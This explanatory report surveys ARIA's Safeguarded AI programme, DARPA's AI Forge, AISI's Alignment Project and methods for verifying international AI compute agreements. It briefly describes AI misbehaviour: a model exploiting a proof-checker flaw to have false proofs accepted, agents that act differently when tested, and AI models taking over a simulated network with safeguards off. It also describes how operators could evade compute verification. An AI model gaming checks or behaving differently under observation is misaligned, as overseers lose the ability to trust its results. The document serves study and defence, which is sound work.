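ARIA wanted the 22 theory projects to contribute to a single document rather than compete. The document, about as long as a dissertation, would define the languages for writing models, specifications and certificates. The project leaders work at universities from Edinburgh to Tallinn, or independently, and many use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. By August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed. It did not say why the seven had closed, and they may simply have finished.

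The nine application teams started with particular industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries so that they help balance the British grid. Its AI method trains many devices to make local decisions that work well together, but grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

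### The award that ARIA stopped

ARIA wanted to use the £18 million to create a new organisation. It looked for possible founders and for existing bodies, such as AI laboratories, that might set up an affiliate. The award would go to one non-profit with strong governance and security standards. First, ARIA would pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Teams that had missed the deadline for this money could submit a three-page proposal by 17 August 2025 and prepare for the second phase at their own expense.

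In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody for the second phase. Applications were about to close. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

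Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same in its tests, so he was responding to a trend across four or five models. He now expected many of the abilities the new team would have developed to "come online soon by default". METR's chart in the interview covered software development, so Dalrymple was also assuming that progress there would carry over to writing models and proofs.

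### What a quick cancellation saves and costs

Cancelling the contest freed £18 million, or 31 per cent of the programme's budget, which ARIA moved to tooling. Doing so before the deadline also spared applicants and reviewers some work on a contest that the director did not expect anyone to win. If he already held that view, letting the contest run would have been worse for the applicants than cancelling it.

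The teams had still lost a good deal. Five teams of three people working full-time for the three and a half months would have spent about four and a half person-years on proposals. ARIA had paid the first-phase teams for that time, but they could not recover other work they had turned down, and the late teams received no payment. People planning to found an organisation may have lost the most, because they might have left jobs or made promises to recruits.

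The cancellation may also deter future applicants. Suppose a team has a one-in-five chance of winning an award but thinks there is a one-in-four risk that the funder will cancel it. The team would then put its chance of receiving the award at 15 per cent, and a strong team with other options may decide not to apply. A funder could make this less likely by paying every invited team, including late entrants, for its preparation. It could also say in advance what would make it cancel. ARIA might have announced, for example, that it would cancel the award if an ordinary commercial model could already do a stated share of a set of test tasks. Applicants could then have judged the risk before applying, much as DARPA's teams can read the targets for a phase gate before they start.

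The decision also left ARIA without the non-profit it had wanted, one with unusually strong governance and security. Better commercial models may be able to write the proofs, but they do not provide that governance or security.

### When companies get there first

AI can change a great deal during the three and a half years of a public programme like Safeguarded AI. If models doubled in ability every six months on some measure, they would improve 128-fold in that time. A manager cannot plan well for that, but can ask whether better commercial models would make a project more or less useful.

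Once a general model can write proofs equally well, a model trained specially for the task loses its value, but a proof checker becomes more valuable because there are more proofs to check. This is a good reason for ARIA to have kept the tooling and dropped the model. The tools could still be overtaken if an AI company published its own, or if models worked so well with existing proof software that few people saw a reason to switch.

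Dalrymple answered that AI companies would want to use ARIA's tools, because they need hard tasks to train new models on and a proof checker is harder to fool than ordinary software tests. ARIA therefore plans to publish the toolkit for anyone to use. If the plan works, public money will partly subsidise commercial training, but the resulting models should also be better at using the public tools.

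Commercial progress also undermined a second part of the plan. The applications teams were meant to show that companies could offer AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general chat service. ARIA had thought that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, but concluded in early 2026 that this was wrong. Once anyone can use a dangerous model directly, putting a gatekeeper around another copy does little to reduce the danger. ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications, let the existing teams finish, and said it might extend a few of the best.

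### From gatekeeper to resilience

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, replaced him as director. Her revised thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the changes: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, whether or not AI companies accept restrictions on how they deploy their models.

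The plans for tooling have also become more ambitious. Proof software today mostly suits a person working on text files. Ammann wants a shared database where many AI agents can store models, programs and proofs, with each agent working on its own copy. An agent could make a new entry conditional on a proof, so the database would reject a claimed theorem if its proof failed the check. Other teams are designing ways for a few people to direct this work and inspect the specifications. Social scientists are studying who should decide what level of risk a specification allows.

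ARIA intends applications to start with cybersecurity. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the change, knew this kind of work well from leading HACMS at DARPA. Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall in November 2025, so the new direction did not start with her arrival alone. He wanted the firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which used to run over dedicated wires and now often run over the internet.

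### The £20 million call

ARIA opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It argued that attackers have an advantage because of how people write software today, and that this could change. An attacker who can only send data to a computer has to find an input that makes its software misbehave. No such input would exist if the software had a complete specification and a proof that it met that specification.

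ARIA limits the argument to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes deception, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as power use. A later test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed why this limit matters. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and asked AI models to take over its research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, the better one at a median cost of $168, while an older model failed every time.

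The result shows that strong conventional defences may not hold for long against cheap automated attacks, which supports the case for proof. It does not show that the models could take over any well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The models also benefited from a misconfigured router, which let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. That kind of mistake is outside ARIA's definition of pure cyber, and a proof about the software on each machine would not have prevented it.

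ARIA estimates that a robust solution to pure cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. It bases this on a figure of £5 trillion for the global cost of cybercrime in 2020, which is probably too high, since it would have been 7 or 8 per cent of world output. The call would still be good value if it prevented only £100 million of damage a year, because it would repay its budget in under three months.

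The money was to fund three to six building teams ("blue teams"), at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent red team, at £2 million to £3 million. Six building teams at the top of the range would cost more than the whole budget. An organisation could apply for both roles but not hold both. The building teams would get research funding, while the red team would work under a service contract with payments tied to each cycle.

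ARIA expected each building team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle, which could total £1.4 million over seven cycles, around half of a typical award. Teams will own their software but must publish the specifications and proofs so that outsiders can judge what each team has proved. If a team takes no steps to get its software used within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly.

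### One eight-week cycle

Each cycle has six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. One of ARIA's example targets is a control plane for a WireGuard network. WireGuard creates encrypted connections between devices, and the control plane decides which devices may connect to which. Researchers have verified parts of WireGuard, but ARIA notes that their work does not cover the control plane. The cycle below is invented but follows ARIA's outline of the target and threats.

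In the first six weeks, the team writes a specification stating that the control plane lists a device as able to reach a server only if the access policy permits it. The team proves this by induction. At the start there are no devices, so the statement is true. The team then shows that it stays true whenever somebody adds or approves a device, replaces a key, changes the policy or revokes a device's access. It therefore holds after any sequence of these events. AI agents write most of the code and proofs, while people concentrate on the specification.

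The red team has watched all this and has a week to attack. It takes over a laptop, and an administrator then revokes the laptop's access. The control plane removes the laptop from its list, as the team proved it would. But one server has lost contact with the control plane and still holds the old settings, so it accepts the laptop's connection. The proof was correct, but it covered only the control plane's list, not the copies on other machines.

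In the last week, the builders choose a stronger target: no server may accept a device more than 60 seconds after an administrator has revoked it. A server that has lost contact cannot receive the revocation, so the team makes every permission expire after 60 seconds unless the control plane renews it. But all connections will now drop if the control plane fails for more than a minute, which a power company might find worse than the original risk. The new proof also assumes that every server's clock is accurate, and the red team can attack that assumption in the next cycle.

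ARIA uses these reviews to change teams' targets and does not plan to eliminate any teams. This makes sense if nobody knows what AI will be able to prove in six months, because a fixed target might be impossible at the start of the programme and trivial by the end.

ARIA's red team will have one week to attack three to five different systems, which looks short given that the HACMS red team had six weeks for each main attack on the aircraft. Watching the builders for the previous six weeks should help, but it also takes effort. With four building teams and seven cycles, a £2.5 million contract comes to about £89,000 for each attack.

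### How well AI writes proofs

The call depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed to prove code correct. The seL4 kernel proof took 11 person-years for about 10,000 lines. At that rate, three people working for six weeks, or about a third of a person-year, would verify about 300 lines. A team that verified 3,000 lines to the same standard would be working ten times as fast, although most targets should be easier than a kernel.

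ARIA's main evidence is a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and co-authors. General-purpose language models had to write a program for each of its 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the program met it.

| Language | How a proof works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Automatic solver finds many of the steps | 82% |
| Verus | Similar solver, for programs in the widely used language Rust | 44% |
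| Lean | Author usually has to supply more of the proof | 27% |

In a project with 20 such tasks, people would on average have to finish about four if it used Dafny, 11 if it used Verus and 15 if it used Lean. The failures do little harm, because the checker rejects them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a wrong patch could pass every automatic test and then waste a maintainer's time.

The benchmark supplied the specifications, but in a real project somebody has to write them. A model that writes both the specification and the program could choose a specification that is easy to meet and leaves out what matters. ARIA's point that AI can be used for speed without being trusted holds for the proofs, but people still need to check any specification that AI helped write. Success on thousands of separate tasks is also weak evidence about a large system whose parts depend on one another.

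Models have improved since 2025. Ammann's thesis cites MirrorCode, a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. A human engineer would have needed an estimated two to 17 weeks. But MirrorCode tests programming, and rerunning the 2025 benchmark with current models would show more directly how well they write proofs.

Flaws in proof checkers will also matter more as models get better at writing proofs. Suppose a checker has a rare flaw that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, such as 0 = 1. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so a model that found the flaw could "prove" any program correct. A developer who trains a model by rewarding accepted proofs would be rewarding it for exploiting the flaw. Human mathematicians might never come across such a flaw, but a model that makes millions of attempts could. ARIA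 therefore includes a verified proof checker among its example targets.

### The first teams

ARIA planned to tell the first applicants its decisions by 31 July 2026 and start work on 1 September, so the first cycle should have ended in late October. In November, ARIA was still promising to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". Its account of the call included no results, so it is not yet public whether the building teams beat seL4's pace or how often the red team broke their systems. By September, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, rolling applications were open only to building teams, which suggests ARIA had already found its red team.

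The rolling round had a cut-off of 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA originally planned to review late applications about once a month but changed this to once a quarter. The wait reduces the number of eight-week cycles a team can complete. If a team chosen in November starts work in January 2027, it will have time for at most five full cycles before the programme ends.

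## AI Forge and the Alignment Project: shared calls for research on making AI reliable

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge in June 2026 to pay universities for year-long projects on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a similar fund, the Alignment Project, which it announced in July 2025 with ARIA among its partners. Each programme publishes a list of research problems and pays many small teams to work on different ones, whereas ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award would have given £18 million to a single organisation.

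### Thirty teams and fifteen problems

The case for funding rivals depends on the assumption that a second solution to the same problem adds little. When a funder has a list of problems, solving each additional one can be valuable. Suppose a funder can pay 30 teams, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of solving its problem. If all 30 work on the same problem, at least one team will almost certainly solve it, but the other problems remain unsolved. If the funder instead assigns two teams to each of 15 problems, each problem has a 36 per cent chance of being solved, and the funder can expect five or six solved problems.

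This advantage shrinks if the solutions are useful only in combination. With two teams on each problem, the chance of solving five particular problems is 0.36^5, or 0.6 per cent. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for applicants, describes the work on control as building the parts of one "holistic control architecture", but most of these parts would be useful on their own. A better way to test an AI agent, for example, is useful even if nobody finds a better way to correct one. Somebody still has to make the parts fit together. HACMS paid integrators to do that, but AI Forge's published rules include no such role.

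Small projects also limit what a funder loses when commercial models overtake the research, as happened to ARIA. But each team needs its own application, agreement and computing, and a team with a year's funding can't build anything very large.

### A line in the AI Action Plan

AI Forge carries out one recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan argued that AI is hard to rely on where lives are at stake because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on three subjects, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute that ran the TrojAI tests.

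Interpretability means making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Control means building systems that reliably do what people intend. Adversarial robustness, which was also the aim of GARD, means that a system keeps working correctly under deliberate attack.

In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. It published 15 of them on 1 June and promised to revise the list every six months. *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement, argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, adds that the work needs both large-scale computing and deep research, which neither companies nor universities can easily combine alone.

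The claim of neglect is only partly convincing. Any company that sells AI agents wants them to stay within their permissions and resist attack, and leading AI companies already do research on all three subjects. But fewer customers need one of DARPA's examples, an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any of it. The case for public money is strongest for needs like this, and for shared tests that no company would pay for alone.

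The table gives the aims of both lists so far. The later list comes from *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by GovSignals, the software company that runs the programme's website.

| Area | Aims in the first cycle | Aims in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the causes of a model's behaviour; trace failures that develop over a long series of interactions; explain models automatically and accurately; explain agents' actions; judge AI-generated science | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
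| Control | Build models that follow intent and recognise their limits; record where a system's parts came from; contain agents; correct them in use; predict how they will perform | Keep agents within authorised limits; keep them steerable as conditions change; control AI systems that do research |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand corrupted training data; defend against attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents; protect systems that keep learning; measure robustness credibly | Preserve a mission against attackers who adapt; keep AI secure and available through disruption |
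| Assurance | Not a separate area | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; justify continued trust in a system over time |

The change from 15 challenges to nine mostly regroups topics rather than narrowing the scope. Judging AI-generated science, for example, moved from interpretability to assurance. The clearest change of emphasis is that controlling AI systems that do research is now a separate challenge, whereas the first guide mentioned it only as one use for containment. Broader challenges make it easier for researchers to find one that fits their work, but harder for a panel to compare two proposals under the same heading.

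A published list also reflects the funder's assumptions. DARPA's first guide says the benefits of letting military systems learn continuously from new data outweigh the risks. A team could win money to make such systems safer, but a project on whether armed forces should use them at all would not fit the challenge.

### One abstract per university

DARPA began by asking each university for a single response, authorised by a senior official, describing what it could do. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gave staff until 16 June to send the research office up to 250 words each on their achievements and facilities, and the office decided what to include. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and takes them as proof of urgent demand for the programme, although universities lose little by expressing interest in federal money.

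GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the rules for the first cycle. DARPA and NSF lead a Governing Council, which chooses the projects, and a non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the paperwork. A university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and selects the winners, and Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council.

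A university may submit only one abstract per cycle. If several arrive, the council considers the first that meets the rules, so research groups at the same university could end up competing to submit first. The limit spreads opportunities among universities regardless of their expertise in AI, so a university with five excellent groups gets the same single entry as one with a single new group. Researchers can partly get round this by joining other universities' teams as co-leaders, since the rules don't limit how many abstracts may name the same co-leader.

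If 129 universities each spent two weeks of one researcher's time on an abstract, the total would be about five person-years. If the council then funded six projects with six full-time researchers each for a year, it would support 36 person-years of research. The time spent applying would be noticeable but tolerable, and the five-page limit helps to keep it down.

Only US universities and military academies may lead a project, and its leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part if they get approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part, but companies and consultants may work under a university if Riverside Research agrees. These limits are understandable in a defence programme, but they exclude some of the people best qualified to lead the work.

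DARPA's original request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, including overheads. If a university's overheads are 60 per cent of its direct costs, about $940,000 is left, enough for six researchers at $150,000 each before computing costs.

DARPA wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify the work, including commercially. It told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. Teams working on different problems also have less reason to hide findings from one another than rivals in a contest do, although they may still compete for funding in the next cycle.

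### What the first cycle produced

The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals, but neither DARPA's programme page nor the forum's website lists a winner, so there are no research results to assess. In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By October the forum had published the second list of challenges and promised a new schedule for 23 October.

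Projects take a year, but DARPA revises the challenges every six months, so it will have to choose at least some problems before it knows which earlier ones proved tractable. The second list, for example, appeared before any team had demonstrated anything. Teams will also usually see their subject redefined before they finish, though their work can still have value. The mismatch may be unavoidable when AI changes so fast.

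In October 2026 the Pentagon and NSF agreed to coordinate some of their research. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative. The Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives the same figure but not the number of years it covers. At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects if none of it went to administration or computing. DARPA expects to make several awards a year.

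### What the AI companies get and give

AI companies helped write the first list of challenges, and *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) shows them as the forum's scientific advisory board. DARPA also told universities that it would share their responses with company representatives who joined the forum. It offers companies that take part help from university researchers and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems.

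The companies' knowledge is valuable because an outsider may spend a year on a problem that a company has already solved. But the same companies will sell the systems that this research is supposed to test, and a list that eight of them must agree on is unlikely to include a question that none of them wants answered. The first list did include some subjects that are awkward for them, such as agents that recognise a test and behave differently in it. Project selection now matters more, and DARPA could reassure people by publishing which companies advised on which proposals.

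### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's fund covers a broader subject than AI Forge. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including when they become too capable for people to check all their work. The institute invited proposals from fields outside machine learning, including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Its advisers include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

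The institute launched the fund with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits. In February 2026 the institute announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. The fund had reached £27 million and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most £450,000 per project. It planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

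Pooling money this way partly addresses the underfunding problem, because each contributor pays only a share of the cost. But an organisation that contributes nothing can still read the published papers, so every member has a reason to give less than the work is worth to it. A government can start the pool, run the selection and make up part of the shortfall.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. It said the money would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not affect how the institute chose projects. The arrangement is sensible because a company that adds money after the vetting has little chance to influence it. Pressure may come later, because an institute that hopes for another contribution next year has some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the contributor, even if nobody asks it to.

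Companies influenced AI Forge by helping to choose its problems, whereas they influence the Alignment Project by helping to fund an agenda that a government institute wrote. The Alignment Project gives companies less control over the research questions, as long as the public share of the funding remains large enough for the fund to survive without any one company.

The institute also draws on more of the world's researchers because it can fund people outside Britain. AI Forge has a narrower membership, but the military and intelligence agencies that take part can explain what they need, perhaps more freely than they would in an international forum. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that reprinted a letter from Marge, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military use.

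### Can a small grant study the strongest models?

A common criticism of small university grants is that the most important models belong to companies and cost too much for universities to train. A team with £450,000 can study a small model thoroughly, but its findings may not apply to a large one. TrojAI's detectors, for example, often did poorly on models unlike those their designers had used.

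Both programmes offer computing. If the Alignment Project's 60 teams shared Amazon's £5 million equally, each would get about £83,000. In practice, teams that need computing could get more, because theorists may need none. AI Forge provides cloud access to models and computing, with no fixed limit on computing per project. It asks teams to estimate and justify what they need, so the limit will depend on what the council approves.

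Teams can use computing credits to run a model whose weights are public, or to send questions to a company's private model and study the answers, but the credits don't give them access to the private model's internals. They don't need that access for AI Forge's challenge on tracing long-running failures, which is specifically for methods that work without it. For the challenge on finding the internal causes of a model's behaviour, they will have to use public models unless a company grants deeper access, which the published rules do not guarantee.

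This weakens the criticism for some projects but barely affects it for others. A mathematical result about when a weaker judge can check a stronger system's work does not depend on access to any particular model, but a claim that a method explains the behaviour of the strongest models depends on access to those models. For such claims, an hour of supervised access to a company's model may be more useful than another £100,000 of computing. A company could also run the team's software on its own machines and return the results, as NIST did for TrojAI's detectors, so the team would not need the weights.

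### What would count as success

According to its guide, DARPA will measure AI Forge's success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks. The guide gives no numerical targets like those for Intrinsic Market Resilience. That is reasonable for 15 very different problems, but a partnership can last for years without producing anything useful.

DARPA and NSF both expect the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Adoption alone is a poor measure of this work, because a good test might show that a system is not ready, and the programme would then have succeeded by slowing adoption. DARPA could instead count the decisions its tools changed, whether for or against adoption.

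The Alignment Project is harder to evaluate. Some of its theoretical work may take years to affect how people build AI systems, and much of it never will. Counting published papers would mainly measure how active the teams were. The institute could pay a separate team to test each practical method on a model released after the project ended. It would need to reserve money for this now, because grant holders have little reason to help others look for faults in their work once their funding has run out.

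## Research on verifying international AI agreements: what a public programme would fund

Verifying compliance with AI agreements needs different research from the reliability work that AI Forge and the Alignment Project fund. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build verification tools. These tools would let governments and companies deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

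More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later and named Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it asks for mechanisms to be ready and does not call for a slowdown now. The reason is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind.

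### What an inspector would have to establish

Suppose states agree to give notice before any training run of more than 10^25 operations (roughly, additions or multiplications). The EU's AI Act already uses this figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' reports of their own computing, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

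A country declares a data centre with 50,000 AI chips and one training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four claims. Applied to this rule, they are:

- The declared run took place as described and was no larger.
- It met the rule, so the country gave notice if the run needed it.
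- The 50,000 chips did no other large job that the country left out.
- The country has no hidden chips that could do such a job elsewhere.

The third claim is hard to verify. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for Nvidia's H100, the site can do 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The declared run accounts for less than 5 per cent of that. The site may have used the rest to answer customers' questions, or for a secret run well over the limit.

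A cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the weakest. If three of them would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time and the fourth only 20 per cent, the whole system would catch a cheat about 20 per cent of the time. The agreement also has to define a single training run. Otherwise a company could train a model up to the limit, stop, and call the next stage a new run.

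### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

AI chips are well suited to counting because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then visit later to check whether a random sample of the chips is still there. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work today for new chips.

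The problem is accounting for existing chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Its search covered only large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Together, a million chips could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours.

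The smallest site that matters depends on where the limit is set. Published proposals would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The times below assume the same chip speed as before, and the last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 | Could a satellite pick it out if nobody disguised it? |
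|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually, from its cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years | Probably not, as its chillers look like a hospital's |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years | No, as it fits in a 12-metre container |

An inspector could nearly ignore sites too small to see from space if the limit on training compute were 10^27 FLOP, but at 10^25 a site of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in under ten months. Estimates of what satellites can detect rest largely on one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that disguised its building might hide 10,000 chips or more. Electricity records would not necessarily expose them, because smelters and paper mills also draw constant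 power.

Even a perfect count shows only where the chips are. The next methods are meant to show what they do.

### Letting the chips keep the log

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that a chip's built-in software should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records showing how training had produced each snapshot, and an inspector could later check the snapshots against those records. A chip could also count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software might be able to change them.

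A log is useful only if its owner cannot alter it or switch it off. One safeguard is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Another is confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Both exist in commercial chips, but their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. A state would have far better opportunities to tamper with a chip than the student had, because it controls the building and may control the chip's manufacturer.

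Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes a tamper-proof box that holds an AI chip and a small second processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The second processor could report how many operations the chip had done, or stop it at an agreed limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions built into new hardware and versions that engineers could add to existing machines. Nobody yet knows how much the second processor would slow the AI chip, and Al Ramiah and colleagues still call the design conceptual.

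Ansari puts on-chip counting among the least mature methods. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have it. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. Replacing four million older chips sooner, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

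Inspectors can attach their own devices to the network so that they don't have to trust the chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. A network tap copies a random sample of this traffic, and the inspector checks whether it matches the declared job. Traffic from a secret run usually would not match.

Someone trying to cheat could encrypt the traffic, or arrange the work so that little traffic passes the tap. Taps between server racks are fairly easy to install but miss whatever happens inside a rack. Taps between chips would miss much less, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced networking hardware.

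Power meters are simpler and less precise. The inspector estimates how much electricity the declared jobs should have used and checks whether the site used more. If that estimate can be off by 10 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. Software that classifies a chip's activity from power and network readings has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in data centres whose operators were not trying to evade detection.

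In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues are the most hopeful about devices outside the chip. They think engineers might design, build and install some of them within several months. That looks like a best case, because the report also lists many open questions about the cost and difficulty of doing it at scale. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress.

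### Re-running a sample of the work

The declared records themselves can also be tested. During training, a developer regularly saves the model's current state. An inspector can take one saved state, repeat the next stretch of training on trusted chips, and see whether the result matches the next saved state. Repeating everything would double the computing bill, so the inspector picks stretches at random. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

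1 − (1 − f)^n

At the site with 50,000 chips, a secret run of 10^25 operations would take up 5.8 per cent of capacity over 100 days. If the operator covers this time with invented records of equal size, 5.8 per cent of the records are false. Ten random checks would expose the fraud 45 per cent of the time, and 51 checks would do so 95 per cent of the time. If the operator spreads the secret run over a year, the false share falls to 1.6 per cent and the inspector needs 188 checks for the same 95 per cent chance. The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of records, so the method suits very large sites as long as the false share is not tiny.

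The formula assumes that a false record always fails when the inspector reruns the job. But an operator could resubmit a genuine old job or declare a program padded with steps that the chips never ran. An inspector can search for duplicates and examine the code, but Baker and colleagues consider padded programs especially hard to detect.

An operator can also defeat random checks by splicing, which means joining the records of two different runs and presenting them as one to conceal where a model came from. Only the stretch containing the join is false. If the run has 10,000 stretches, 300 random checks have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. The remedy is to run a test that needs little computing on every stretch, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights, and then fully repeat any stretch that looks suspicious. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments,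 and nobody has proved that they catch every kind of forgery.

Honest records can also fail a check, because chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice. If one honest record in 200 failed, an innocent operator would fail at least one of 51 checks 23 per cent of the time. In the experiments so far, this variation has been small compared with the signs of cheating. An agreement would still need steps between a failed check and an accusation, such as a request for an explanation and then a closer look at the same records.

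### Proving things without revealing them

The operator must not be able to rewrite the records after learning which ones the inspector wants. A cryptographic commitment is a good way to prevent this. The operator computes a short string from each record and hands over the strings immediately. The string does not reveal the record, but nobody can later produce a different record that matches it.

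Harack and colleagues design a system around this. The operator's data centre produces commitments as it works. The encrypted records then go to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A computer there confirms that the records match the commitments, runs the inspector's tests and releases only the results. This keeps the records secret from the inspector and can also keep the tests secret from the operator.

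A commitment shows that the records have not changed, but they may have been false from the start. A full cryptographic proof of training would also establish that the declared program and data produced the model. This would remove most of the uncertainty about whether records were forged, but it would not cover training runs that nobody declared. Ansari rates this as one of the least mature methods as well, whereas commitments rely on cryptography that is already widely used.

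### Inspectors and whistle-blowers

Verification methods that rely on people are the closest to being ready. Inspectors can look for unlisted rooms, compare serial numbers, check that idle chips are switched off and interview staff. An agreement can also give staff a confidential way to report violations. Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the other state's permission.

Large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the sampling formula puts the chance of at least one report at roughly 95 per cent. With 30 people, the chance is 26 per cent. A state would choose those 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the true figure would be lower. AI will also reduce the number of engineers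 needed for a secret training run, making insider reports less reliable as the need for them grows.

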